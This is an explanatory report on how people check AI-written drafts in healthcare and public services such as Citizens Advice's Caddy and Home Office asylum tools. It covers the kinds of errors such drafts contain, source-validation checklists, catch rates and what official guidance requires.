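# Human checking of AI-written drafts in public services and healthcare: source-validation checklists and how many errors they catch

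## What reviewers are asked to check, and what can be wrong with it

In human checking of AI-written drafts, a language model writes the first version of a document and a person checks it before anyone uses, sends or files it. In healthcare the document may be a clinic note, a summary of a hospital stay or a reply to a patient. In public services it may be an answer to a benefits question or a summary of someone's case. The text is an AI draft until a reviewer (a clinician, caseworker, adviser or supervisor) approves it and takes responsibility for it, a step called sign-off. A source-validation checklist is a fixed list of questions the reviewer answers about whether the draft's sources exist, support its claims, are current and agree with one another.

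The practice has spread quickly, mainly through ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation or meeting and drafts the written record. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a market directory that listed more than 88 such products for clinics in August 2025, up from 40 in April 2024.

### From source to sign-off

The workflow has four steps: source material, AI draft, human review and sign-off. An example from public advice work is Caddy, an assistant that Citizens Advice (a British network of advice charities) built in Greater Manchester and later developed with a UK government AI team. An adviser with a client types in a question. Caddy searches trusted sources such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet, the charity's own reference library, and drafts a reply. A supervisor reviews the reply before the adviser sees it and passes the answer on, according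 to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), an account from the umbrella body for Scottish charities. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser gets the supervisor's comments instead, according to the project's own notes, *Introducing Caddy*. The process takes about four minutes from question to checked reply, according to DSIT's *Caddy*, a summary from the UK's science and technology department.

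In a clinic, the source is usually a conversation. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of ambient scribes, describes how that conversation becomes a note. A microphone records the consultation, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. A language model drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with extra context from the patient's record, and the clinician edits and approves it before it enters the record.

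NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users approve any output before further action. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user "responsible and accountable" for accuracy and requires a check every time. The same guidance lets organisations delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless they need them to monitor the tool, so the review may well be the last chance to compare the note with what people said.

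### How the draft is made, and why it can be fluent and wrong

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word from the words before it. To write a draft, it needs source material. A scribe supplies a transcript, and a hospital summary tool supplies the notes in the patient's record. A tool like Caddy searches a document store and supplies the passages it finds, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

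The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the retrieval method for a chatbot that answers the public directly. The developers filter government pages to favour authoritative and up-to-date ones, then split them into sections by heading. The software searches for sections similar in meaning to the user's question, even if the wording differs, and re-ranks the results. The model receives the selected sections with an instruction to answer only from them and to cite them. The developers write that retrieval "determines what content the LLM sees". If the search misses a paragraph containing an exception to a rule, the model's answer will omit that exception.

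Even with the right material to hand, a model can produce false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the patterns of its training text, but some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from anything else about them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true. In the second stage, the model could learn to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

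A model is likely to invent text where its source has blanks. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a 2023 model, summarise 100 emergency notes from which software had removed identifying details. They told the model to add nothing that was not in the note, but its most common invention was text that filled one of the removed passages, and in one case it supplied a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", for a patient who had a migraine. Real clinic notes have somewhat different gaps, such as unclear speech and missing follow-up dates.

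The wording of an answer also doesn't reliably show when a model is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 142 factual questions. The researchers asked each question once in full and once with the key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". These were short quiz and exam questions with no source document attached, and the researchers had turned the models' reasoning down or off, so the percentage can't be assumed to hold for clinic notes. Still, the result suggests that reviewers who check only the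 sentences that sound unsure could miss many errors.

### Errors that opening the source will expose

A fabrication is content or a citation that no source supports. One GPT-4 summary in the emergency department study listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the doctor's note never mentioned. A misreading is content that misstates a real source. Draper and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that symptoms had lasted one week when the patient had said one year. Williams and colleagues separate the two by checking whether the correct value appears anywhere in the source. If it does, the error is a misreading; otherwise it is a fabrication.

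A reviewer can find both misreadings and fabrications by opening the cited source. To catch a misreading, the reviewer finds the relevant passage and compares the numbers, dates and negatives. A fabrication takes longer to confirm unless the draft points to an exact place, because the reviewer has to read the whole document before concluding that nothing in it supports the sentence. A citation to a document that does not exist is easier to catch, since the search fails at once.

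Checking an AI scribe's note against the transcript doesn't catch errors in the transcript itself. O'Kane and colleagues report a test in which one speech recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. A note based on that transcript would match it, so only the recording or the clinician's memory would expose the mistake.

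### Errors that the draft gives no sign of

An omission is information that the source establishes and the draft should include but does not. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) gives an invented but realistic example. A woman of 34 who takes oral contraceptives becomes breathless after a long flight. Her oxygen is low, and a scan finds a clot in her lung. The AI draft reads "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." This is accurate, but it leaves out the flight, the contraceptives and the low oxygen, and so most of what would explain the clot to the next doctor.

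Checking that draft sentence by sentence against the chart will not reveal that the flight is missing. The reviewer has to start from the source and check whether each item belongs in the draft and whether it is there. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) write in *OmitEHR* that there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". In their data, the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions came to 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. Even whether a summary covers a given sentence is not always clear. Two clinicians who judged 300 sentences reached an agreement score of 0.647, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A clinician can rely on memory just after a ten-minute consultation, but mostly not when approving the summary of a two-week stay.

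In public services an omission often takes the form of a missing condition. LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people on low incomes, tested the government's chatbot in May 2026 and asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the answer opened with a confident "No", although the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income, not just the pension. The answer pointed to the threshold only further down, where a hurried reader could miss it. Another answer, that no capital gains tax would arise on a house given to a sister, was wrong outright because it left out the rule that generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value.

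Stale guidance is a rule, rate or clinical recommendation that was once correct but has since been replaced. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a Google search in which the AI overview gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. The figures came from a neglected GOV.UK page. Since February 2026, the fee to incorporate a company has been £124 or £100. This was a public search tool with no reviewer, but if an office's AI draft had given the same answer, a reviewer who opened the cited page would have found £40 there and passed the draft. To catch the error, the reviewer would need the current rule from another source, or at least a reason to suspect that the page was out of date.

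Retrieval does not reliably screen out outdated pages. When an office changes a policy limit from 30 days to 60, the two versions are so close in meaning that a search by meaning scores them almost the same, as *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. A model given an outdated document tends to follow it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without it. The experiment supplied the document on purpose, so it measures what happens after a bad retrieval, not how often one occurs.

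Conflicting records are two or more sources about the same person or rule that cannot all be right. For example, the GP's system may list one dose of a medicine and the pharmacy's another. Such conflicts are common. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, a study of older patients on many medicines, compared the accounts of patients, GPs and pharmacists and found inconsistencies in 21.8% of the medicines, affecting 71.9% of the patients. A draft that takes its medicine list from one of these sources looks complete and matches its citation, so the reviewer has to open a second record to discover a conflict, and may then have to phone the patient or the prescriber to resolve it.

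Stale guidance and conflicting records are easy to overlook in research too. Williams and colleagues compared each summary with one emergency note, and Draper and colleagues compared each with one transcript. Both teams counted inventions, inaccuracies and omissions, but because they treated the single source as the truth, they could not count an outdated or disputed source as an error.

### Measuring the check

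The catch rate is the share of the errors present in drafts that reviewers find and correct. A false alarm is a warning about, or a correction of, something that was right. The residual error rate is the share of drafts still wrong after review, and it is the figure that matters to the patient or the claimant. If each faulty draft contains exactly one error, then

residual error rate = share of drafts with an error × (1 − catch rate).

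Suppose 20 drafts in 100 contain an error and reviewers catch 70% of them. Six drafts in 100 are still wrong after sign-off. If a better model halves the faulty drafts to 10 in 100, but reviewers see fewer mistakes, become less careful and catch only 40%, six in 100 will still be wrong.

Assuming one error per draft overstates how often review produces an error-free draft when drafts contain several errors. If a draft contains three errors and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so roughly two-thirds of such drafts go out with at least one error. The formula also leaves out false alarms that lead a reviewer to replace a true statement with a false one.

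A single catch rate can also be misleading, because it depends on the mix of errors. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 fabrications. A reviewer who caught 90% of the fabrications and 20% of the omissions in such a batch would have an overall catch rate of about 27%. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors the drafts contain, so researchers run planted-error studies, in which they put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

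Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is one reason to expect reviewers to miss some errors. It can lead people to follow wrong output even when they have information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds that it can lead people to fail to act because the software did not prompt them.

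People who accept most of this still disagree about how far to rely on human review. Some consider it an adequate main safeguard. SCVO's account of Caddy calls the supervisor "a crucial safeguard", and NHS England relies on the clinician's check to keep the record accurate. Others think reviewers can't do everything that sign-off requires, since the errors described above occur where a busy person has little reason to look. A third group thinks human review works only with automated help, such as software that flags likely omissions or shows the evidence for each statement beside it.

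## What a source-validation checklist asks, step by step

A source-validation checklist gives reviewers specific questions to answer in a fixed order. Without one, two conscientious reviewers told to "check the draft" might do very different things, with one rereading the text for anything odd and the other opening every source.

University of Calgary's *Evaluating AI Outputs*, a handout for students, comes close to such a list. Students should ask whether the AI tool cites real sources, what kind of sources they are, whether the tool actually consulted them and whether its text represents them faithfully. They should also look for what is missing. The handout has no question about whether a source is out of date, and its setting is coursework, where a mistake costs marks. A clinic or a benefits office needs a longer list:

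1. Split the draft into claims that a person can check.
2. Does the cited source exist?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it the version in force?
5. Does it apply to this place and this person?
6. Do the other records agree?
7. What is missing?
8. Record the result, and escalate anything the reviewer can't settle.

Two invented cases show what each step can and can't find.

In the first example, a woman asks an advice office in May 2026 whether she can get the Travel Help Grant, a made-up benefit. She earns £328 a week. The AI draft reads: "You cannot get the grant, because your weekly income of £328 is above the £320 limit." It cites page 4 of an advisers' guide in the office's document store. But the limit rose to £335 on 6 April, so she qualifies.

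In the second example, also invented, a hospital's heart clinic writes to a 71-year-old man's GP on 28 May. The clinic asks the GP to halve his 5 mg daily dose of bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because his pulse is too slow. It also asks for a pulse check in four weeks. On 2 June he goes into the same hospital with pneumonia. The GP's list doesn't yet show the change, and the admitting doctor copies his medicines from a GP record dated 12 May, including bisoprolol at 5 mg a day. On 9 June the AI draft of his discharge summary lists bisoprolol 5 mg, "continue".

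The times below are rough guesses for the benefits answer. Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents in *Regulating the drafting fiction* and found that few of those written specifically about AI scribes state how long a careful review should take.

### What the cited source can settle

The reviewer first splits the draft into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own. The benefits sentence contains three: she earns £328 a week, the limit is £320, and these two facts rule her out. Each entry in a medication list contains four claims, because it gives a drug, a dose, a frequency and a status such as "continue" or "stopped", so a list of eight medicines contains 32. Splitting doesn't itself expose errors, but it makes the reviewer less likely to miss a false claim in a sentence that is partly true. Splitting the benefits answer might take half a minute. In a long summary the reviewer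 can't give every claim equal attention, and would do best to start with doses, amounts, deadlines and the word "not", where a mistake could do most harm.

Next, the reviewer opens the link or searches for the title, which takes about 15 seconds and exposes invented citations. Both drafts pass, since the guide is in the document store and the admission list is in the hospital record. Passing this check proves little, though, because a real source may have played no part in the answer. The University of Calgary handout warns of "post-hoc citations", sources that an AI tool attaches after it has produced its answer. For a note from an ambient scribe, the reviewer needs to open the recording or transcript before sign-off, while it still exists.

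For the third question, the reviewer compares the claim with the exact passage in the source. This can reveal misreadings and statements that the source doesn't support at all. Checking one figure with a page reference might take 45 seconds. Small wording errors matter. Atiku quotes a warning from Hywel Dda, a Welsh health board, about scribes confusing "does" with "does not", and one from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care about "medication" and "mediation". NHS England also warns that a patient's hypothetical remark could be recorded as a confirmed diagnosis. If the scribe has translated the consultation, NHS England suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the note too.

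Both invented drafts also pass this step, because page 4 of the guide does give £320 and the admission list does give 5 mg. A reviewer who stopped here would approve two errors despite having traced both figures to their sources.

### Whether it is the right source

The reviewer checks whether a source is the version in force by looking for the date on the document, any notice that it has been replaced, and the date from which the current rule applies. This might take three minutes, because the reviewer has to leave the cited document and find the issuing body's current page.

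The reviewer finds the benefits error at this step. The guide's cover reads "April 2025", and it carries no replacement notice because the office saved its copy before the new edition came out. But the department's rates page gives a limit of £335 from 6 April 2026. The reviewer also has to check which date matters, because £320 would be the right figure if the woman were asking about a claim for March.

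Replacement notices help, but they go out of date too. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* carries a notice that the Generative AI Framework for HMG has superseded it. In February 2025 the government updated that framework and renamed it the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), so a civil servant who follows the notice and stops at the framework is one version behind.

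A copy stored on another site may never receive a notice. Atiku's paper, published in October 2026, cites NHS England's April 2025 scribe guidance from a copy on a local medical committee's website, although NHS England has since issued a second version. Even a new page may no longer be updated. The health technology news site HTN reported the launch of NHS England's information governance guidance on scribes on 30 March 2026 (*Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches*, 2026). According to a banner now on NHS England's page, updates to the site's content ended on 31 March.

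For a patient's record, checking the version means asking when someone last confirmed the information and what source they used. The admission list in the discharge case looks recent because it is dated 2 June, but its contents come from the GP record of 12 May. A careful reviewer would see this mismatch as a first hint of a problem.

The fifth question is meant to catch sources that are genuine, current and accurate but don't apply to the case, as well as material from another patient's file. For example, OIPC BC's *PIPA and AI scribes*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, explains a provincial privacy law to private practices and most primary care clinics. It does not cover the province's health authorities or most of its hospitals, which come under a different Act. If one of those hospitals relied on it, the hospital would be following the wrong law. Answering the question might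 take a minute. Both invented drafts pass, because the guide in the woman's case covers the area where she lives, and the man's name, date of birth and hospital number all match.

### What lies outside the cited source

The reviewer opens at least one record that does not derive from the cited source and checks whether the two agree. This might take two minutes if both are on the same system, or days if someone has to contact another clinic.

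The reviewer finds the discharge error at this question, when the heart clinic's letter shows a dose of 2.5 mg. The letter's later date doesn't prove that it is right, because a ward doctor may have raised the dose again for good reason. The patient may also never have collected the new tablets, so the reviewer has to ask him what he takes at home, and then a prescriber has to decide on the dose. In the benefits case, the woman's payslips and case file both show £328, but nothing in them would reveal that the rule had changed.

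Agreement between records is weak evidence if they share an origin. The ward's drug chart also shows bisoprolol 5 mg, but the ward copied the dose from the admission list, which came from the GP record, so the three records count as one source.

To find omissions, a reviewer goes through the source and checks that the draft includes what the reader needs. Staff at State Records of South Australia, the state's records authority, advise people to know the original content before they use AI on it, since someone who doesn't may take the AI's text "as gospel". This check might take two minutes for the benefits answer. For a hospital stay, just reading the source would take 29 minutes, at three seconds for each of the roughly 580 sentences that Lin and colleagues found per admission. A reviewer with less time could work from a short list of what a discharge summary must contain, such as changes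 to medicines, the reasons for them, pending results and follow-up.

In the discharge case, this question turns up a second error. The clinic asked for a pulse check in four weeks, and the draft doesn't mention it. In the benefits case, correcting "no" to "yes" creates a gap, because the woman now needs to know how to apply and by when, which a refusal didn't need to include. That is a good reason to ask this question last.

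Finally, the reviewer records the result, which might take a minute, and passes on anything unresolved. The benefits reviewer corrects the answer, notes the rates page and reports the old guide so that someone removes it from the document store, because otherwise the next draft may well cite £320 again. The discharge reviewer takes the conflict to a prescriber before discharge so that the patient doesn't go home with the wrong tablets. For a less urgent conflict, the draft could give both versions and name the person who will resolve it. The ten principles in the UK Government's Playbook include having "clearly documented review and escalation processes".

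These guesses add up to about ten and a half minutes for a one-sentence benefits answer. Two-thirds of that time goes on the three questions about the version in force, the other records and what is missing. Caddy's whole process takes about four minutes. Even if the guesses are double the true times, an office that wanted the full list on every draft would have to set aside time for it. It could instead use the full list only for answers that affect someone's money or treatment, and check the rest more lightly.

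### How a hurried reviewer can tick every box

Suppose the benefits reviewer has a queue of cases and the checklist only has boxes to tick. The guide opens, so the source exists. Page 4 gives £320, so the guide supports the claim. The cover has no replacement notice, so the guide looks current. It covers the right area, the payslips match the case file, and the draft answers the woman's question, so nothing seems to be missing. The reviewer approves the draft, which wrongly tells the woman she doesn't qualify for the grant.

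The discharge summary passes just as easily. All eight medicines match an admission list that is only a week old and has the right name on it. The reviewer checks one other record, the ward's drug chart, and it matches too. Every heading in the summary has text under it.

The reviewer made all of these ticks honestly, but the one for "current" means only that they saw no sign of a newer version. Anyone who reads the form later will take it to mean that the rule is in force. Mistakes like this can stay hidden for a long time. *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit*, from the UK Government, describes someone who quietly uses AI for a report without "having the time to check their output", and warns that nobody may notice until there is a crisis.

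Better wording makes it harder to tick a box without checking. A reviewer can tick "Is the source current?" after a glance, but has to look up the current rule to answer "What is the limit now, from what date, and where did you find it?" For the discharge summary, "Do other records agree?" could become "Which record did you open that wasn't copied from this one?"

The answers to these questions give someone else evidence to check. For the benefits case, the entry might read "£335 a week from 6 April 2026, department's rates page, opened 14 May 2026". For the discharge summary, it would give the date of the clinic letter, the sentence about the dose and the name of the prescriber who decided. A supervisor can use the entry to repeat the check, and when the limit next changes, the office can search for answers that relied on the old one. State Records of South Australia asks for evidence that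 is "clear, transparent and available to audit". In a clinic that deletes its transcripts after sign-off, the entry may be the only record left of what the reviewer compared.

Writing down evidence takes longer than ticking a box, and it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A hurried reviewer could truthfully write "page 4, April 2025 edition" and still approve the £320 limit, but the next person to check would see the old date. If the software fills in the field by copying the draft's citation, that advantage mostly disappears, because an entry no longer shows that a person opened the source.

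### Two ways to run the list

With a read-and-do checklist, the reviewer reads one question, does that check, records the result and moves to the next question. With a do-then-confirm checklist, the reviewer checks the draft in their own way, then stops before sign-off and goes through the list to make sure they have covered everything.

Read-and-do suits new staff and unfamiliar kinds of draft because reviewers don't have to remember to look for a replacement notice. It is slower, and experienced reviewers may resent it. Do-then-confirm fits more easily into a clinician's or adviser's normal work, but it makes it easier to tick items from memory. The benefits reviewer who has just read page 4 will remember checking the limit but may forget that they checked it only against the guide.

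An office could have reviewers use read-and-do for the steps that reveal the two invented errors, which are checking the version in force and checking other records, and do-then-confirm for the rest. Trials would be needed to show whether either format helps reviewers catch more errors.

### What official checklists and guidance contain

Official guidance tends to require review without breaking it into steps. Atiku found that official bodies broadly agree that someone must check an AI scribe's note, but give much less detail about how.

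The Ontario privacy commissioner's checklist, published in January 2026, has four parts, covering governance, development, procurement and use, according to *Responsible Use of AI Scribes in the Health Care Sector*, a summary by the Canadian law firm Torkin Manes. The part on use includes review of the records themselves. The commissioner's companion guidance, which Atiku quotes, requires that AI-generated health information be "reviewed for accuracy" before it enters the patient's record. It also requires software that flags unreviewed content and prevents its disclosure until someone has verified it. Those controls could make the review hard to skip, but they don't specify what the reviewer should check or what to check it against.

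The items Atiku quotes from the Saskatchewan commissioner's checklist are about privacy and procurement. They cover written consent, having staff available to take notes by hand when a patient refuses, contract terms, and whether the organisation has completed a privacy assessment.

British Columbia's checklist has six questions on accuracy, all about the product or its vendor, including how often the scribe makes errors and whether a third party measured them. No item covers how to check an individual note against its source. The guidance that precedes the checklist does require the responsible professional to review and edit every output before it enters the record, and a companion sheet, OIPC BC's *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, calls human review "mandatory before clinical use". The commissioner also expects reviewers to grow complacent, and recommends regular audits of the scribe's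 accuracy and of whether staff follow the review policy.

The checklist has this emphasis because its drafters decided to "stay in our lane of privacy and access oversight", as McIntosh, a provincial privacy official, explained in IAPP's *Canada's provincial DPAs discuss approach to medical AI scribe guidance*. A privacy regulator's checklist shouldn't be expected to serve as a clinical one too, so a clinic that completes it has assessed a product and a contract but still needs a method for checking its notes.

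NHS England goes a little further, requiring users to check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct mistakes before filing. Users should also consider whether details about other people belong in the record. The section on accuracy doesn't specify how long a meaningful review should take, or whether users should compare the note with their memory, the transcript or the recording. In separate guidance for organisations that adopt scribes, NHS England lists missing information and automation bias among the risks and calls for continuing audits of clinical documentation.

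For government more widely, the Playbook's principles require people to validate high-risk decisions that AI influences. The UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* describe this as making sure "a trained and qualified person reviews outputs". The older guidance to civil servants is no longer in force, but two of its instructions are more concrete and still sound. Staff were told to verify every fact against other reliable sources that they could cite, and to consider whether a summary was missing key information.

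Australian guidance is more specific about what can go wrong. Atiku reports that the Australian Commission holds clinicians responsible for the "quality and accuracy" of an AI scribe's summary. It also warns that a scribe can invent a diagnosis and add or omit treatment steps, so reviewers know what to look for. State Records of South Australia gives more general advice, which is to fact-check the text and keep records that make it possible to investigate when something goes wrong.

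| Document | What it asks about a draft | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario commissioner, as described by Atiku and Torkin Manes | Review for accuracy before filing | Governance, procurement, privacy |
| Saskatchewan commissioner, as quoted by Atiku | Nothing in the quoted items | Consent, contracts, privacy |
| OIPC BC | Review and edit before filing | Privacy law, vendor's error rates |
| NHS England | Is it accurate? Does a translation need a second check? | Data protection |
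| UK Government, Playbook principles | Human validation of high-risk decisions; an escalation route | Government use of AI |
| Australian Commission, as quoted by Atiku | Is it accurate? Are there invented diagnoses, or added or missing treatment steps? | Safe use of scribes |
| State Records of South Australia | Are the facts right? Is there evidence to audit? | Record-keeping |
| University of Calgary | Is the source real? Did the tool consult it? Is the text faithful to it? What is missing? | Coursework |

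No entry in the table includes the question of whether the rule is still in force, which is the one that exposes the £320 error. This omission is partly reasonable for an ambient scribe, because its main source is a conversation that has just ended and has no newer version. The question matters when the scribe also draws on the patient's record, which may contain an old medication list. For a tool like Caddy, which drafts answers from stored guidance, the question applies to every answer that depends on a rate or a rule.

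## The case for human review as the main safeguard

Many organisations that use AI drafts treat the reviewer as their main protection against errors, partly because the reviewer usually knows the case. A clinician was in the room with the patient, for example, and a caseworker has the claimant's file. Reviewers also had a duty to check the facts before AI drafting was introduced. In April 2026 an MP asked how the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, keeps faulty AI summaries away from asylum caseworkers. The minister answered that caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant" before they decide (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

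Sign-off also leaves someone accountable. In answers published by SCVO, Stuart Pearson, who leads innovation at the Citizens Advice group that built Caddy, made this point about immigration advice, which UK organisations need accreditation to give. He explained that Caddy doesn't advise anyone directly, because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each response. The supervisor can also refuse the draft, which nobody can do when a chatbot answers the public directly.

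On this view, the AI draft is an extra input to a process that would work without it. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A bad draft should then take up some of the reviewer's time without changing the outcome.

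Defenders can add that people also skim, forget things and copy numbers wrongly when they write without AI. It is therefore fairer to compare reviewed AI drafts with what the same staff would have written on their own, rather than with perfect work.

This argument is strong if reviewers still do the reading they did before. If the draft replaces some of that reading, reviewers may know the case less well and find it harder to carry out their existing duty to check.

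### Caddy: a supervisor for every answer

Caddy is a good test of the argument because its supervisors were already advising trainees before the software existed. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, a trainee adviser with a difficult case used to message a supervisor, who identified the legal issues and suggested what to do. As demand grew, trainees waited longer for replies. With Caddy, the supervisor checks a draft instead of writing a reply from scratch.

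At first Caddy could search only GOV.UK and AdviserNet. Each draft links to the relevant pages so the supervisor can open them. The supervisor can enter edits and extra context in a box and click thumbs up or thumbs down. After approval, the adviser explains the answer to the client in their own words. Citizens Advice also required that clients always speak to a person and that advisers know when information came from AI.

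An audience member at the SCVO event asked Pearson whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step and the money better spent on training. He replied that training was also essential, but that the supervisor reduced the risk of AI errors, "especially in areas where accuracy is paramount".

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), the government team that developed Caddy with the charity, tested it in a randomised controlled trial. Stanford Justice Innovation describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used Caddy in more than 1,000 calls and that researchers compared them with a control group. Supervisors passed about 80% of the answers to advisers without revision. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in their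 advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The last two results are the advisers' own opinions and don't measure what happened to the clients.

i.AI reports that Caddy halved response times. Stanford Justice Innovation gives the change as ten minutes to four, which is a slightly bigger cut. A Sky News report, reposted as Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), instead has the average phone call falling from eight minutes to four. Those figures measure different things, but both suggest that a supervisor's check can fit inside a process that is still much faster than the old one.

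The 80% figure is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Justice Innovation takes it to mean that Caddy "provided correct answers 8 out of 10 times". If a supervisor approved an answer that gave last year's benefit limit, it counted as a success. If supervisors approved 800 out of 1,000 answers, the figure would be 80% whether all 800 were correct or 40 of them were wrong, and it would be 100% if they approved every answer without reading it.

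Supervisors stepped in on about one answer in five, so they weren't simply approving everything. Stanford Justice Innovation attributes the weaker answers to vague questions from advisers and a narrow range of sources, which didn't always cover specialised welfare and debt cases. But the intervention rate doesn't show what share of errors supervisors caught. To measure that, i.AI would have needed to test supervisors on answers with planted errors, or have a specialist recheck a random sample of approved answers without knowing what the supervisor had decided.

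Other advice charities measure their tools in a similar way. The Money Advice Trust, a UK debt charity, had AI draft more than 500 letters confirming the advice clients had received. The trust's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* reports that over 45% were ready to send unchanged and another 47% needed edits that took less than two or three minutes. These figures help with planning staff time, but they don't measure how many errors remained in the letters that went out.

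Later versions of Caddy may not send every answer to a supervisor. At the time of the trial, DSIT described Caddy's content as "always reviewed and validated by advisors and supervisors". *Building better frontline services*, a later i.AI page, reports that Caddy is in more than 40 local offices and "routes responses for human checks when needed". The page doesn't specify when a check is needed, but the wording suggests that some answers now reach advisers without one.

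That would fit the plans Citizens Advice described in 2025. Some advisers wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the team was exploring this for experienced staff. The team also wanted to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without review, and perhaps later a chatbot for clients. Pearson expected to automate responses that were consistently correct.

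Caddy's answers still reach the client through an adviser, who may well notice a strange one. But the trial tested a system in which a supervisor reviewed every answer, so its results may not hold if supervisors review only some. An office might also decide that the supervisor is unnecessary because the approval rate is high, but that rate doesn't show how many errors supervisors missed. Before removing the check for a type of question, an office should have someone independently test the approved answers.

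### The asylum pilots: a second check behind the first

The Home Office tested two tools in 2024 for decisions with much higher stakes. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. The caseworker who decides the claim reviews the output of both tools.

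The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had a tool with colleagues who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot period, 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
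| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. For policy search, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Both figures come from caseworkers' own logs, and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability, so they may not be typical.

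After the first phase, 26 of the 60 caseworkers answered a survey about the summaries. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey, as it appears to.

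One reason for doubt may have been that the summaries had no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers therefore had to search a document of perhaps 50 pages to verify one sentence, and some said this reduced the time they saved. Policy search did provide references, and users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Caseworkers also had to open the full policy document before relying on the tool. Of the 39 who answered the policy search survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately and 5% were not.

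To find out whether the tools affected decisions, the Home Office looked at a dip-sample, a small selection of finished cases that had been through its normal quality assessment. Assessors upheld a similar share of decisions with and without each tool, and attributed none of the failures to the interview-summary tool. Defenders of human review ask for this kind of comparison with unaided work, and the result is somewhat reassuring. But the evaluation doesn't give the size of the dip-sample, and a small one could easily miss a modest difference. Caseworkers also said in interviews that the summaries hadn't influenced their decisions, though someone affected by automation bias might not notice it.

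The result for interview summaries has a larger problem. Before the pilot used any summary, technical specialists reviewed it for accuracy. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Because caseworkers never saw the removed summaries, the pilot couldn't show whether they would have caught the errors. Its good result reflects the specialists' check followed by the caseworkers' check, not the caseworkers' check alone.

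The specialist check doesn't seem to have continued in routine use. On 20 April 2026, when an MP asked about error rates, Norris repeated the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% and said that the summarisation tool was not yet operational. It became operational a week later. The day after that, Norris answered the question about keeping faulty summaries from caseworkers by pointing to their duty to read all the evidence and to regular quality checks, one of which covers whether the caseworker considered every document. For policy search, he also described continued testing by specialists and an inbox for reporting errors, and said that a similar approach for summaries was "being set out". He didn't mention anyone reading each summary before a caseworker received it, although that would have been the obvious answer.

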